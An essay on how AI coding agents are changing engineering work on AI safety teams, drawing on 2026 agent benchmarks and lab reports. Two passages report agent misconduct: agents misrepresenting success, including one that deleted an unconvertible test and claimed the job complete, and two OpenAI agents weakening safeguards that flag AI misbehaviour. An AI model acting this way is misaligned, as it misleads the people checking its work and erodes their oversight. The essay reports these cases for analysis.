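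The jobs are still hard to get, and 80,000 Hours blames a shortage of managers. Olsson had noticed the same limit at Google in 2018, and MIRI and Redwood ran into it later. Agents could ease the shortage by giving experienced staff more time, but they could also leave newcomers worse off, because a manager who can hand a small task to an agent has less reason to teach a beginner to do it.

The review's description of empirical work has hardly changed since 2023, so it is weak evidence of what employers want in 2026. Several of its facts are older still, including a 2020 figure for engineers' pay and a 2022 estimate that about 300 people work on the technical side of the field. DeepMind's test is probably less useful now too, because an applicant can have an agent do much of a reproduction. Safety teams have not stopped recruiting, and Google DeepMind's was still advertising jobs in July 2026.

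### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI gave its researchers agents early and has measured the results in unusual detail, most recently in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which came out on November 18. The company sorted the tasks that researchers had handed to agents by how long each would have taken a person. It then estimated how often the agents finished without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

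| Task | Period | Finished without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| | October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs trained models and serves their output | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

People monitored the early preference experiments. In 2019, a reversed sign caused GPT-2 to learn to write obscene text while OpenAI's researchers slept, and an agent reading samples overnight might well have stopped the run. The low figure is for a kind of programming that has become more important since then, because generating long answers now takes up most of an RL run.

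Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the other 75 percent of serving tasks as failures. That overstates the failures, because OpenAI counted only tasks that agents finished alone, and agents may have completed some of the rest with human help. In an earlier OpenAI report, from September, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention, according to The Rundown AI, a technology newsletter.

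Part of the rise since March may also have come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents. Suppose agents could finish 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones all year. If researchers raised the share of easy tasks from 26 to 72 percent, the overall rate would double from 23 to 46 percent with no improvement in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely among tasks of similar length, so the agents probably did improve, but OpenAI's figures don't separate that improvement from the change in tasks.

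### Whether cheap code means fewer engineers

The simplest reading of these figures is that engineers matter less than before because their main product has become easy to produce. A survey in the November report offers some support for this. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff.

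The median respondent would have given up only 30 percent of the team's computing power for the same agents, so losing that much seemed about as bad as losing 40 percent of the team's people. The question was hypothetical, and respondents who imagined a smaller team may not have imagined leaving it themselves. Still, their answers would have been odd in 2021, when Jones wrote that a shortage of great engineers was holding back Anthropic's safety work.

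Anthropic, using a different measure, estimates that Claude, its family of language models, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights each task by the time people would spend on it, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one of its examples, Claude found the fault in a data pipeline, a kind of diagnosis that once took Rahtz weeks. It then repaired the pipeline, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to put it into use.

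Agents can be expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. By comparison, the median Bay Area software engineer earned $222,000 in 2020, or roughly $890 per working day. OpenAI's figures are based on what customers would pay, which may be far more than the work costs OpenAI, but a small nonprofit would pay the customer price. An engineer who uses agents sparingly may therefore be worth a lot to such an organization.

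### Directing agents and catching their mistakes

OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per day. More than two thirds of them averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. Such a researcher has become something like the manager of a small team. This is the basis for the opposite reading, that each good engineer now matters more because more work depends on their instructions and checks.

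Agents' work needs checking, though most of it is honest. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of them. One agent, assigned to convert a program's tests to a new format, deleted a test it could not convert and then reported the conversion as complete.

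At that rate, someone who oversees 50 sessions should expect about one serious misreport, and reading every line to find it would use up much of the time the agents had saved. The sessions came from a public collection and from Transluce's own work, so the rate inside an AI laboratory could be higher or lower. The rate also excludes ordinary mistakes, which an agent reports in good faith.

This kind of checking is hard in preference learning. With a bug like Rahtz's unscaled images, an agent could truthfully have reported that the program ran and its tests passed, and someone would still have had to suspect that the result was wrong.

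In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI, EconoTimes reports. Safety teams build and maintain such safeguards, so agents create some of the engineering work that is still left to people.

However, engineers can become more valuable without more jobs opening for them. If agents let one person do the work of three, a team with a fixed list of projects needs fewer people, while a team with a long list of worthwhile projects can keep everyone it has and use more. In 2021 Redwood's Nate Thomas thought researchers had done less than half of the alignment work then possible, which suggests that AI safety could use more engineers, provided that someone can identify the projects and pay for them.

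OpenAI's staffing fits that view. Contributions to safety and alignment, which the company counts in workweeks, rose 77 percent from January to September 2026, while agents were taking over more of the programming. This was the largest absolute increase of any research area OpenAI tracked. The company attributed it to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face. The count is only a rough guide to where people directed their effort, and it does not separate engineers from scientists.

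### Choosing experiments, with the programming taken away

Even if agents write all the code, someone has to decide what it should test. Many people in the field call this skill research taste, and it is the usual candidate for the skill that will be scarce if agents do the programming. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) divide research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and try to measure the last two separately from programming skill.

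They did this by splitting each run between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, could describe experiments in words but could not write or run code. A second agent, the Coder, which was always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the program, ran it on one H100 GPU and reported the results. The Researcher then proposed the next experiment. A run ended after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first.

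Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to take the Researcher's place. They paid each expert to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The Coder was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the standard. The tasks are secret, to keep solutions out of training data, but they include modeling human preferences, which is what a reward model does in RLHF.

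The main measure is how much compute a model needs to match the expert. If the expert's run ends with a certain score after 40 GPU-hours and the model reaches that score after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and the results differ enormously between them. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, most of it salary.

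The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, ignoring how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. So the models were rapidly getting faster at reaching a good result, but their best results were improving more slowly. Speed is valuable to a laboratory whose researchers would rather have fewer colleagues than fewer GPUs.

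In a side experiment, Opus 4.8 worked as both scientist and engineer. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder. The difference was well within chance, and doing both jobs cost about half as much. The traditional division between the two roles seems to bring little benefit for a model.

### Where the human experts did better

The experts had one clear advantage in how they ran experiments. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

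Rahtz learned the same habit after only one of three identical runs worked. A researcher without it can spend weeks building on an improvement that was due to chance. But an engineer could add the habit to an agent's instructions as a simple rule, so it may not remain a human advantage for long.

The experts' and models' submissions were about equally original in this test. A Claude model with web access compared 540 of the models' submissions with published research and found none with a truly new component. Most of the better ones combined existing methods. Of the experts' submissions, 72 percent were combinations, 20 percent followed a known recipe and 8 percent changed a known method in some way. Forty GPU-hours may be too little compute for anyone to risk a new idea.

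The clearest reason for caution is that every task came with a reliable score, which usually took under ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and the data behind it on four tasks, telling the model only that a hidden measure existed, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is probably unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores.

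If the drop is real, it matters more for safety research than for most machine learning, since preference learning is meant for goals without a reliable score. In nearly every run without a score, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often tested on public data that resembled its guess about the hidden measure, while the older Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

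### Choosing what to study

While TasteVal gives everyone the problem to work on, Anthropic used a benchmark called TASTE to test a judgment closer to a research lead's. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for empirical safety research, and experienced safety researchers rated them. The model being tested has to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs.

Collecting the ratings was as hard as it had been for summaries in 2020, and the remedy was similar. At first, one group's ratings matched those of other researchers 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. When the raters discussed their differences and Anthropic kept only the ratings they felt sure of, agreement rose to 68 percent. For the final 92 pairs, Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark 77 percent of the time.

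Claude Fable 5, the best model in the test, agreed 60 percent of the time when it reasoned at length and 48 percent when it reasoned briefly. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the 60 percent result is only just distinguishable from guessing. The gap between 60 and 77 percent is the best direct evidence that people still choose safety projects better than models do.

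It is evidence about agreement, though, and doesn't show who was right. Jaffe and Sherburn, contrasting TASTE with their own benchmark, point out that nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones the field learned something from. Experienced researchers may share a prejudice, just as labelers in 2019 may have shared a liking for copied sentences. Anthropic also left out the pairs on which the researchers disagreed, and those might be the ones where good judgment matters most.

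OpenAI's researchers gave a similar account in interviews. They complained about "AI slop" and the agents' judgment, and said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, came from people. They said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI nonetheless maintains that "humans are still central to AI development."

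### How long an advantage in judgment might last

If good judgment were already the main limit on research, faster programming would do little to speed it up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

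*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the idea that human judgment was already holding everything back. But METR had no comparison group without AI, and its estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

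Readers of the same assessment disagree about how much has changed. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that she thinks the company has already crossed it. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts. The estimate of 1.9 has such a wide interval that it is compatible with either view.

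These changes make a PhD harder to recommend on the old grounds. In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought AI could plausibly transform society by the end of the 2030s, but it still advised people considering a doctorate to give more weight to how well the program suited them than to that date. Someone who starts a PhD in 2027 to develop research judgment will probably finish between 2031 and 2033. TasteVal's three-month doubling time would have to lengthen a great deal for the experimental part of that judgment to be scarce by then. That could easily happen, since the trend was measured over less than a year on eight tasks.

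An engineer who joins a safety team now risks having the job change within months, but will work beside the people who choose the projects. Gleave thought researchers learned to choose projects this way. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into the field from other quantitative work in less than a year. One of the OpenAI researchers interviewed in November expressed "no confidence" that their edge over the agents in research ideas would last.
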